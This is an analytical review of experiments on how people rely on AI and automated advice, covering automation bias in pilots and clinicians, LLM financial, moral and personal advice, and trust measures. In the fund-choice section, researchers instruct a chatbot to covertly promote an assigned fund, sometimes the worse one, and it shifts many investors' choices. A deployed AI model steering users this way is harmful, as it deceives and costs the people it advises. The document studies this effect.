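If an AI is right more often than its users, anything that makes them accept its answers more often will usually make them more accurate, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria looked at 16 advertisements for used cars and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had judged every car from its photographs, from its technical details, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the other two. The researchers selected the cars so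 that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time.

They expected the separate verdicts to help people decide when to accept the overall one. Instead, people accepted it more often regardless of whether it was right:

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts as well |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong answers | 58.1% | 64.2% |

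The gap between the two rows shrank slightly, from 11.7 points to 10.5, so people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet their accuracy rose by about 2 points. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain was

0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 ≈ 2.2 percentage points.

This rise in accuracy was not statistically significant, although the changes in both rows of the table were. In signal detection terms, the separate verdicts lowered people's threshold for accepting advice. If the AI had been wrong more often than right, the same display would probably have made people less accurate.

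People never judged the cars without the AI, so these agreement rates don't show how many people it persuaded. But the researchers randomly chose who saw the separate verdicts, so the differences between the columns are a fair estimate of the effect of seeing them.

Showing people that the two separate verdicts on a car agreed made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. They accepted 80.0 per cent of right answers when they could see the agreement and 70.8 per cent when they couldn't. For wrong answers, the figures were 75.0 and 62.5 per cent. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict made almost no difference. The figures for wrong answers are less certain because they come from only eight cars whose verdicts agreed and eight whose verdicts conflicted.

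People took agreement as a reason to accept the answer, as they did with the unanimous AI panels in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, although here the same model produced both verdicts. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was equally accurate whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, but did not tell participants this.

Some participants also saw written explanations for the AI's verdicts. These raised acceptance of right answers from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent and acceptance of wrong answers from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent. Both the second increase and the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance. The explanations improved accuracy by about 3 points but did not clearly help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts were right 66.9 per cent of the time, the best result of any group.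 They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted every overall verdict.

### Trust questionnaires and behaviour

Asking people how much they trust an AI is easier than recording two answers to every question or recruiting a control group. People who report more trust tend to follow AI more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI and how often they followed its advice. The questionnaire answers therefore account for about 18 per cent of the variation in following. Shaw and Nave found that people who reported more trust in AI consulted the chatbot more often and accepted more of its wrong answers. But participants filled in the questionnaire after answering the questions, so using the chatbot may have influenced their trust.

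A trust questionnaire can also miss a change in behaviour. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words behind the AI's verdicts, the rate of correct switching rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent. The average trust rating on a seven-point scale was almost the same with the highlighting (4.40) as without it (4.45).

Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI when they should. Their review includes only studies that measured behaviour, and it doesn't estimate how closely ratings and behaviour match. But the conclusion also follows from what the ratings measure. A rating describes someone's general impression of an AI, while relying on it well means accepting its right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. A person who accepts everything an accurate AI says and a person who catches most of its few mistakes could both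 rate their trust in it six out of seven.

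## Automation bias in monitoring and professional tasks

Pilots and control-room operators often supervise an automated aid while doing other work, and most of the time the aid displays nothing. They have to decide whether to act on its messages and how closely to watch the instruments when there are none. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term "automation bias" for using an aid "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*).

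The bias can cause two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt when other available information contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Agreement and switch rates can't measure omission errors, because the aid gave no answer to agree with or switch to.

### The flight simulation

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in 80 students. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a project report for NASA. Each student used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red, or their aircraft passed a marked point on the map, they had to press a particular button. Half the students also had an aid that displayed a message whenever they needed to press a button. They knew that the aid could be wrong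 and that the gauges and map never were.

The session included 100 events. The aid did not flag six events that required a response, and it gave a wrong instruction in six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unflagged events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65 per cent). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

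Over all 100 events, the students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for the students without it. They gained about 11.2 on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and lost about 2.3 on the events it failed to flag and 3.9 on those where it gave wrong instructions. The abstract of the 1999 article describes the students without the aid as outperforming the others, which is true only of the 12 events the aid got wrong.

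Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, teaching students about the two kinds of error, and displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. None of these changes significantly reduced omission errors.

Professional pilots also make commission errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, but they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the warning alone would not be enough reason to.

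A decision aid that is wrong may do more harm when it recommends an action than when it only describes the problem. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews an experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped pilots when the information was right. When it was wrong, pilots with either aid did worse than unaided pilots, and the harm was greater when the aid also recommended an action.

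### Alarms and silence

An alarm can influence people both when it sounds and when it doesn't. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* calls acting when the alarm sounds "compliance" and taking no precautions while it is silent "reliance". This meaning of reliance is narrower than the usual one, which covers any use of a suggestion. False alarms give people a reason to respond less when the alarm sounds, while missed hazards give them a reason to keep checking for themselves when it is silent.

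Alarm designers usually have to trade false alarms against misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task while a small display showed nearby aircraft. An alarm sounded or lit up when it predicted a conflict, meaning that an aircraft would come within three miles. In one experiment, the alarm gave as many false alarms as misses. In another, a more sensitive setting produced four false alarms for every miss.

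| Out of 80 aircraft | Less sensitive alarm | More sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, with alarm | 36 | 42 |
| Conflict, no alarm (miss) | 10 | 4 |
| No conflict, with alarm (false alarm) | 10 | 16 |
| No conflict, no alarm | 24 | 18 |
| Chance that an alarm means a conflict | 78% | 72% |
| Chance that silence means no conflict | 71% | 82% |

Pilots have less reason to believe the more sensitive alarm when it sounds, but more reason to trust its silence. They complied with it less, as Meyer's distinction predicts, and did better on the tracking task, presumably because they could go longer without checking the traffic display. They also identified conflicts more accurately.

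In a small experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that people who had seen an aid miss problems during training later made fewer omission errors, but just as many commission errors. The effects of misses and false alarms aren't always this separate. In some experiments, frequent false alarms also made people less willing to assume that all was well when there was no alarm.

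When a hazard is rare, most alarms are false, even if the alarm system is good. Suppose 10 of 10,000 aircraft are on course for a conflict, and an alarm detects nine of them but also sounds for 5 per cent of the rest. It will sound about 509 times, and fewer than 2 per cent of those alarms will be real. A controller who finishes another task before checking an alarm may therefore be acting sensibly. But people don't adjust fully to poor warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding throughout the experiment to warnings that carried no information.

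### Watching people check

A person who checks an aid's diagnosis and a person who accepts it blindly give different answers only when the aid is wrong, which may happen just once in a session. Researchers can therefore learn more by recording the checking itself.

Reichenbach and colleagues studied 88 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but these were hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. The researchers recorded what share of the data needed to verify the diagnosis each student opened, and how long the student took to accept or reject it.

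The students had trained for hours to find faults by themselves, and the researchers had told them always to check. Eleven of them still accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end. Six of the 11 had not opened all the data they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not properly report what they had seen, so they seem to have looked at the contradictory readings without taking them in. Only one person apparently noticed the contradiction and sided with the aid.

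These numbers are tiny, but the distinction matters for prevention. Keeping the raw data on the screen permanently might help people who don't open them, but do little for people who look without noticing. The proportion of people who make such errors also varies a lot. Manzey and colleagues review two earlier experiments with the same kind of task, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

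Eye movements are another measure. Wickens and Colcombe recorded how much of the time pilots looked at the tracking task instead of the traffic display, which indicates how much they relied on the alarm to detect traffic. The method is harder to use with medical images. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* had only three radiologists, discarded readings in which the equipment had captured too little of the person's gaze, and left wrong prompts out of its main analysis. Even a perfect recording would show only where someone looked, which doesn't prove that they checked the information properly, as the four students who opened all the data but missed its meaning show.

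People check an AI's suggestions less, or act less on the mistakes they find, when doing so takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction required extra effort.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, so that the system would seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

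| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so each gap combines the harm from wrong advice with any help from right advice. Comparing the same readers with and without AI avoids this problem. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which marked an aneurysm that wasn't there on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of those scans as clear without the AI, but only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63 per cent as clear both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the experiment can't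 show that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammogram results suggest that they aren't.

Training also made a difference in a larger experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 American clinicians to choose treatments in written cases of patients who had trouble breathing. An AI estimated the chance of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For conditions the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without it and 50 per cent with it. Accuracy fell by 10 percentage points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time.

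Jabbour and colleagues also tested hiding predictions that were probably wrong. Half the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of these predictions. They overtreated patients about as often as clinicians working alone, so hiding false positives worked. But they failed to give a needed treatment 42 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent without the AI. Every clinician in this group had ticked a box confirming that a patient whose prediction was withheld might or might not have the condition. Many may still have assumed that the patient didn't have it, which would make this an omission error. Tiredness could also explain some of the increase, because the cases without AI always came first.

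An AI's real mistakes can mislead specialists as well. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again after a two-week break with predictions from a working AI system. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in 7 per cent of the estimates made with it, an expert whose first estimate had been on the correct side of a clinical cut-off switched to the wrong side, where the AI's prediction also fell.

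That 7 per cent is much lower than the mammogram figures partly because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right. If the AI contradicted a correct first estimate in 14 per cent of cases, for example, experts would have given up half of those correct answers. Some experts might also have changed their estimates after two weeks even without the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it increased the weight experts gave to the AI and made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less.

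Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors even after they have been trained in using AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. These doctors' top diagnosis was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for doctors who got error-free advice. If these averages cover all six cases, the drop in accuracy on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. The trial doesn't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have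 done alone, because no group worked without ChatGPT.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tried to reduce such errors among 72 doctors trained in AI. Some doctors saw a figure for ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each of its recommendations. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of doctors who saw the recommendations alone. Three other language models produced the ratings, so some doctors may have followed the ratings instead of thinking harder about the case.

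It isn't clear that wrong advice does more harm because it comes from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment that gave clinicians the same wrong advice labelled as an AI's or a human expert's and found no difference in their accuracy. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on scans that a person or an AI had already read. They were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from the AI.

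### Good advice that professionals don't use

Those second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified. Distrust can therefore prevent some professional errors and cause others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the West Point military academy with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice from an AI more often than they accepted wrong advice. These error counts depend on both how often the AI was right and how willing people were to follow it.

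*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known trial in which AI help went unused. Fifty American doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, while others may never have seen any because they had to write their own questions to the model. Researchers could distinguish these explanations from a record of each conversation, but not from the final scores.

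### Planted errors and rare ones

Researchers plant errors in the AI's advice because real ones may be too rare to study. If an AI makes a mistake on one mammogram in 200, it will most likely make none in a set of 50. Researchers can also decide at random who gets wrong advice, which lets them measure the harm it does and compare that harm between novices and experts.

The effect may be larger or smaller at work than in these experiments. About a third of the suggestions in the main part of the mammogram experiment were wrong, as were half the recommendations in the Pakistani trial. Errors this common may make people suspicious, so they might be less likely to notice the mistakes of an AI that is nearly always right. But doctors may also be more careful at work than with written cases, where no patient is at risk. A review of experiments on AI explanations, *Survey for Categorising Explainable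 AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found weaker automation bias, or none, where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Many of the clearest cases of bias came from online workers who had little reason to care about the task.

There is little evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of their patients with the notes of doctors who didn't, and found no detectable difference. This is some evidence that doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but an overall comparison of notes could easily miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a chatbot's mistake.

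The total effect of an AI also depends on how often it is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students became 13.0 percentage points more accurate after seeing AI feedback that was right, and 9.6 points less accurate after feedback that was wrong. If the AI were wrong about 5 per cent of images, and the students responded in the same way, the average change would be

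0.95 × 13.0 − 0.05 × 9.6 ≈ 11.9 percentage points.

If such rare errors made the students stop checking, so that wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 30 points instead, the average gain would still be about 10.9 points. An AI could therefore improve diagnosis overall while making its mistakes much harder to catch, and a patient whose scan it misread would be worse off than with no AI.

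## Advice about money, morals and personal life

Researchers usually can't mark a chatbot's advice about savings, families or careers as right or wrong, as they can with a diagnosis, so they can't count how often people accept its mistakes. They can still randomise the advice and see whether people's choices differ accordingly, or let people act on the advice and ask them later what they did.

### Two pension portfolios

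In the Korean pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, 400 employees aged 35 to 55 could revise a pension portfolio after seeing an AI recommendation that was randomly assigned to be either aggressive or conservative. All belonged to workplace schemes in which employees choose their own investments. The balance was imaginary, but participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (about $20), depending on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation of the years until they turned 60.

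The two portfolios came from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, both leading OpenAI models when the experiment ran in spring 2024. Both models were given the same table of past returns and risks, but GPT-4 Turbo put half the balance into two risky funds, while GPT-4o put only a tenth into them. Each model's answers also varied. The researchers asked each model 100 times and used its most common portfolio, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. An employee who asked either model at home could easily have got a different recommendation.

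To calculate the pass-through, the share of the difference in advice that reaches people's choices, the researchers turned each portfolio of eleven percentages into a single position on the line from the conservative recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1):

position = sum of [(aggressive − conservative) × (chosen − conservative)] / sum of (aggressive − conservative)²

Each pair of round brackets holds the difference between two percentages for one product, and both sums run over all eleven products. The products on which the recommendations differ most count most. For example, the aggressive portfolio holds 10 percentage points less of the safest product than the conservative one does, and 25 points more of one very risky fund. If someone moves a tenth of her balance from the safest product to that fund, her position rises by

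(10 × 10 + 25 × 10) / 1,350 ≈ 0.26,

where 1,350 is the sum of the squared differences.

After adjusting for people's first portfolios, Choi and colleagues found that the difference between the final portfolios of those who saw the aggressive recommendation and those who saw the conservative one was 37 per cent of the difference between the recommendations (95 per cent confidence interval 30 to 43 per cent). The recommendations differed by 40 percentage points in the share they put into high-risk funds, and the two groups' final portfolios differed by about 14 points.

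The aggressive advice raised the expected yearly return by 1.2 percentage points and also raised the risk, but it made no detectable difference to the expected return per unit of risk. The choice of AI model therefore affected how much risk people took.

Pass-through measures the difference between two groups, but individuals responded in different ways. Nineteen per cent of participants changed nothing. Of the other 81 per cent, 95 per cent moved towards the recommendation they had seen, and the average move covered about half the distance (0.51). The average falls to 0.41 if the people who changed nothing count as 0. This is a weight of advice for a whole portfolio, close to the usual average of 0.39 for numerical estimates.

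The 0.41 and the 37 per cent are similar but measure different things. Nobody in the experiment revised a portfolio without seeing advice, so the 0.41 may include changes that people would have made anyway on a second look. Such changes should be about equally common in both groups, so they largely cancel out of the pass-through. People also seem to have responded to the particular advice they got, because their changes closely tracked the gap between their first portfolio and the recommendation they had seen, and were unrelated to the gap between that portfolio and the recommendation they had not seen.

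Some people may have resisted because they overestimated their own choices. Twenty-seven per cent believed that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3 per cent. Those who wrongly believed this revised their portfolios as much as everyone else, but less of their revision moved them towards the AI's portfolio. But the researchers asked about these beliefs after the decision, so some people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

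### A chatbot that promotes one fund

Some financial choices do have a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two funds that tracked the same fictitious share index and differed only in their fees. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, up to 100 units. They then chose between a fund that charged 2 units per purchase plus 9 per cent of the final value, and one that charged 6 units per purchase plus 3 per cent of the final value.

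If someone invests x units each time, the final value is proportional to (x − 2) × 0.91 with the first fund and (x − 6) × 0.97 with the second. At 50 units, these are 43.7 and 42.7, so the first fund leaves her with more money however the index moves. At 100 units, they are 89.2 and 91.2, so the second fund is always better. The two are equal at about 67 units. Economists call a fund that always does worse than another "dominated".

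Without advice, 63.7 per cent of people chose the better of two funds. Others first had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote one of the funds, picked at random, and did not tell participants this. In other groups the adviser was a person, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund the researchers had assigned.

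| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot therefore raised the share of people choosing the better fund by almost 24 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and cut it by 29 points when it promoted the worse one. Without advice, about 64 out of 100 people would have chosen the better fund and about 36 the worse one. The chatbot corrected a net 24 of the 36, or two-thirds, and misled a net 29 of the 64, or a little under half.

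The share of people choosing a fund differed by 53 percentage points depending on which fund the chatbot promoted, compared with a pass-through of 37 per cent in the pension experiment. The larger figure doesn't mean that people trusted GPT-5 mini more, because they had to choose one fund or the other and could not compromise. The chatbot also argued for its fund and answered questions, whereas the Korean employees saw only a column of percentages, with a short explanation in half the cases.

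People who did well alone were still easy to mislead. Those who invested at least 67 units chose the better fund 87.7 per cent of the time without advice, perhaps because they looked for the lower percentage fee, which was the right rule for them. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, only 48 per cent chose correctly. For those who invested less, the same rule gave the wrong answer, and only 28 per cent chose correctly without advice. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, between 74 and 86 per cent chose it, depending on how the researchers presented the chatbot.

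In one version, participants learned that another participant, who played the bank, would get a bonus that depended on their decision. Knowing this made no detectable difference, but they didn't learn which fund earned the bonus, so even a suspicious investor couldn't tell which way the advice might be biased. A more specific warning might work better, although Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which explicitly disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence on people's choice of products.

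The human advisers also changed people's choices. Those who were members of the public had much less effect than the chatbot, while the financial advisers came closer to matching it, though only 200 investors spoke to one. Investors knew whether their adviser was a person, so comparing the chatbot with the human advisers can't separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of what the chatbot wrote. The researchers also ran the groups on different days. The comparison between promoted funds is more reliable, because the fund each adviser promoted was chosen at random.

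### Moral advice with and without reasons

Researchers can also randomise which side an adviser takes in a moral dilemma. Landes, Francis and Everett did this in Britain in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), using everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online.

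In the first study, 189 people considered six dilemmas, each with a selfish and a generous option. For each dilemma, they read four sentences in favour of one option, then marked what should be done on a 100-point slider. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice put the slider about 13 points closer to the selfish end than people who read generous advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

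A shift of 13 points is a pass-through of 13 per cent if the two recommendations were at opposite ends of the 100-point slider. The pass-through is higher if they were closer together, which is possible because someone who calls selling to the highest bidder sensible may not mean that it is certainly right.

A second study, with 490 people, recorded answers before and after the advice. It used two dilemmas on which the advice had worked well in the first study, so larger effects were likely. Selfish advice moved people's answers at least 24 points further towards the selfish end than generous advice did. This held even when the same AI had just given participants absurd advice on other problems, such as using interpretive dance to deal with lazy teammates. Those participants trusted the AI less than the others did, but it influenced them about as much.

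The third study tested whether people respond to the reasons an AI gives or only to its recommendation. All 663 participants answered a dilemma, read advice to take the selfish option, and answered again. One group read the advice with GPT-4o's usual arguments. Another read the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to make it equally long. The last group read the advice with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

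The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points the other way. The study did not detect that good reasons worked better than none, although the reported averages imply that good reasons moved people by roughly 10 points. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the AI's recommendation unless something about it looks obviously wrong. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, in which a short justification made no difference to how much ChatGPT's advice influenced people in a life-and-death dilemma.

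Participants who received the bare recommendation could have supplied the argument themselves, because the summary that followed it repeated that the laptop would sell for $300 online, which is the main reason for breaking the promise. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o's further arguments added little, but not that people accepted the recommendation without considering any reasons.

Half the participants in the pension experiment also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommended portfolio. Pass-through was 41 per cent with the explanation and 32 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Reasons may have had a modest effect in both experiments, but neither is evidence that people mostly wait for a good argument before they follow an AI.

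Participants in the third moral study didn't seem to know what had influenced them. Most said the AI had not affected their answer. Those who had read good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but the study found no evidence that they changed their answers more than those who had read none.

### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

In all these experiments, people made their choice on a screen soon after the advice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, instead ran a trial that studied what people did in the following weeks. For this trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the British population, in July 2025. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered 16 questions about it, and then had a 20-minute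 text conversation with GPT-4o.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine versions of this conversation. In eight of them, people discussed a problem from the topic they had chosen. Across these eight, GPT-4o's hidden instructions varied in whether they emphasised safety, called for concrete steps, and included the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked about a hobby or interest. About 95 per cent of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

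Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. The difference is 16 percentage points (95 per cent interval 10 to 22), a relative increase of 27 per cent.

Giving GPT-4o people's personal data raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. The interval for this effect runs from just above zero to 8 points, so the effect could be negligible. The chatbot had only some demographic facts and questionnaire answers, and the researchers suggest that a system with access to hundreds of past conversations could have a larger effect. The instructions about safety and concrete steps made no detectable difference to the share who reported following the advice.

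People reported following advice about health more often (73.0 per cent) than advice about relationships (70.5 per cent) or careers (64.8 per cent). All three figures are below the overall figure of 75.6 per cent, presumably because the researchers calculated them for a different set of people. Younger people, religious believers and frequent chatbot users were more likely to say they had followed the advice, as were people who found it surprising. The last result is some evidence that not everyone simply reported doing what they had already planned.

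### Serious problems and consequential advice

To check whether people follow chatbots only on trivial matters, Luettgau and colleagues combined people's own ratings of how serious their problem was with ratings by a language model that read the conversations. People most often reported following advice about problems of intermediate severity. The rate was lowest among those who rated their own problem as very severe, but it was still 62 per cent.

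The researchers measured the stakes of the advice separately, by having a language model pick out the most important suggestion in each conversation and judge how consequential it was, how hard to undo and how long it would take. More than 60 per cent of people reported following advice even when its stakes were high or very high. There was no clear relationship between stakes and following, though the best estimate was that people followed high-stakes advice slightly less.

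The paper concludes that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Nobody randomised the stakes, so people who got high-stakes advice may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as being more willing to make a big change. Most of the problems were also fairly low-stakes, and the group with the highest stakes was very small. People who followed high-stakes advice may have taken only a first step, such as looking at job adverts after a suggestion to change careers.

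The trial also can't show how readily people follow dangerous advice. A second AI model checked every message before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any that this model flagged as harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09 per cent of all GPT-4o's messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one of these.

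### No lasting gain in well-being

People who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being straight after the conversation than people who had talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the two groups did not detectably differ. The overall well-being score came from questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. On short tests for depression and anxiety, about 6 to 8 per cent of people got noticeably worse, whichever version of the conversation they had.

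People who reported following the advice improved more than those who didn't, and more often said it had made them feel better. But both patterns were at least as strong in the hobby group. Perhaps acting on any advice is good for people, even advice about a hobby. Or perhaps people who were already ready to change something were more likely both to follow the advice and to feel better, or some people report good news about everything. The trial assigned conversations at random, but participants decided for themselves whether to follow the advice, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

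At the follow-up, people whose chatbot had their personal details also had slightly higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't, but it was no higher than the hobby group's. Everyone in the trial, including the hobby group, talked to GPT-4o, so the results don't show whether asking it for advice is better or worse than not talking to it.

### What "three in four follow" means

Luettgau and colleagues write in their abstract that 75 per cent of participants "reported following" the advice, but in their discussion section they write that participants followed it. The difference matters because nobody observed what participants did. Participants had to remember a conversation from weeks earlier and may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge.

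If three in ten of the people who hadn't followed any advice said that they had, the true rates would be lower than reported, at 65 per cent for personal problems and 42 per cent for hobbies. Forgetting could make the reported rates too low, since someone may follow a suggestion and not remember where it came from.

Asking people whether an AI affected them is different from asking whether they did what it suggested. Most participants in the moral studies denied being affected, but this doesn't necessarily mean that people also understate an AI's influence when asked whether they followed its advice. Someone can truthfully report doing what a chatbot suggested and be wrong about whether the suggestion was the reason. For example, a person who was already going to see a doctor about her back would probably say that she had followed a chatbot's advice to see one.

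Subtracting 59.5 from 75.6 doesn't remove the people who would have acted anyway, because the control group also got advice, about hobbies, and reported whether they had followed it. Removing them would require knowing how many people in the control group went to the doctor, spoke to their manager or rang an estranged friend without being advised to. A future trial of this kind could ask the control group about such steps, since everyone picked a topic and answered questions about it before learning what they would discuss.

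After a casual chat about a hobby, 59.5 per cent of people also said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, so a high rate of reported following is not limited to serious personal advice. Part of the 75.6 per cent for personal advice may therefore reflect how people answer this kind of question after a pleasant conversation, or how easy it is to do at least one thing a chatbot mentioned.

The second possibility could account for a lot. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, but each person counted simply as having followed the advice or not. Suppose that a conversation contains ten suggestions and that people take up each one with a probability of 13 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that someone takes up at least one is

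1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75 per cent.

If people received ten suggestions each and had a 13 per cent chance of following any one of them, about three in four could truthfully say that they had followed some of the advice. With six or seven suggestions, the figure falls to 57 to 62 per cent, about the rate in the control group. GPT-4o gave much less advice in the hobby conversations, and this could explain the whole gap between the two groups, but the trial doesn't show whether it does.

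The comparison between chatbots with and without personal data avoids most of these problems. People were randomly assigned to the two groups, which discussed the same kinds of problem and got about the same amount of advice. Any general tendency to say yes should therefore have affected both groups about equally. Personal data probably made people somewhat more likely to report following the advice, though it might have done so by making the conversation more memorable.

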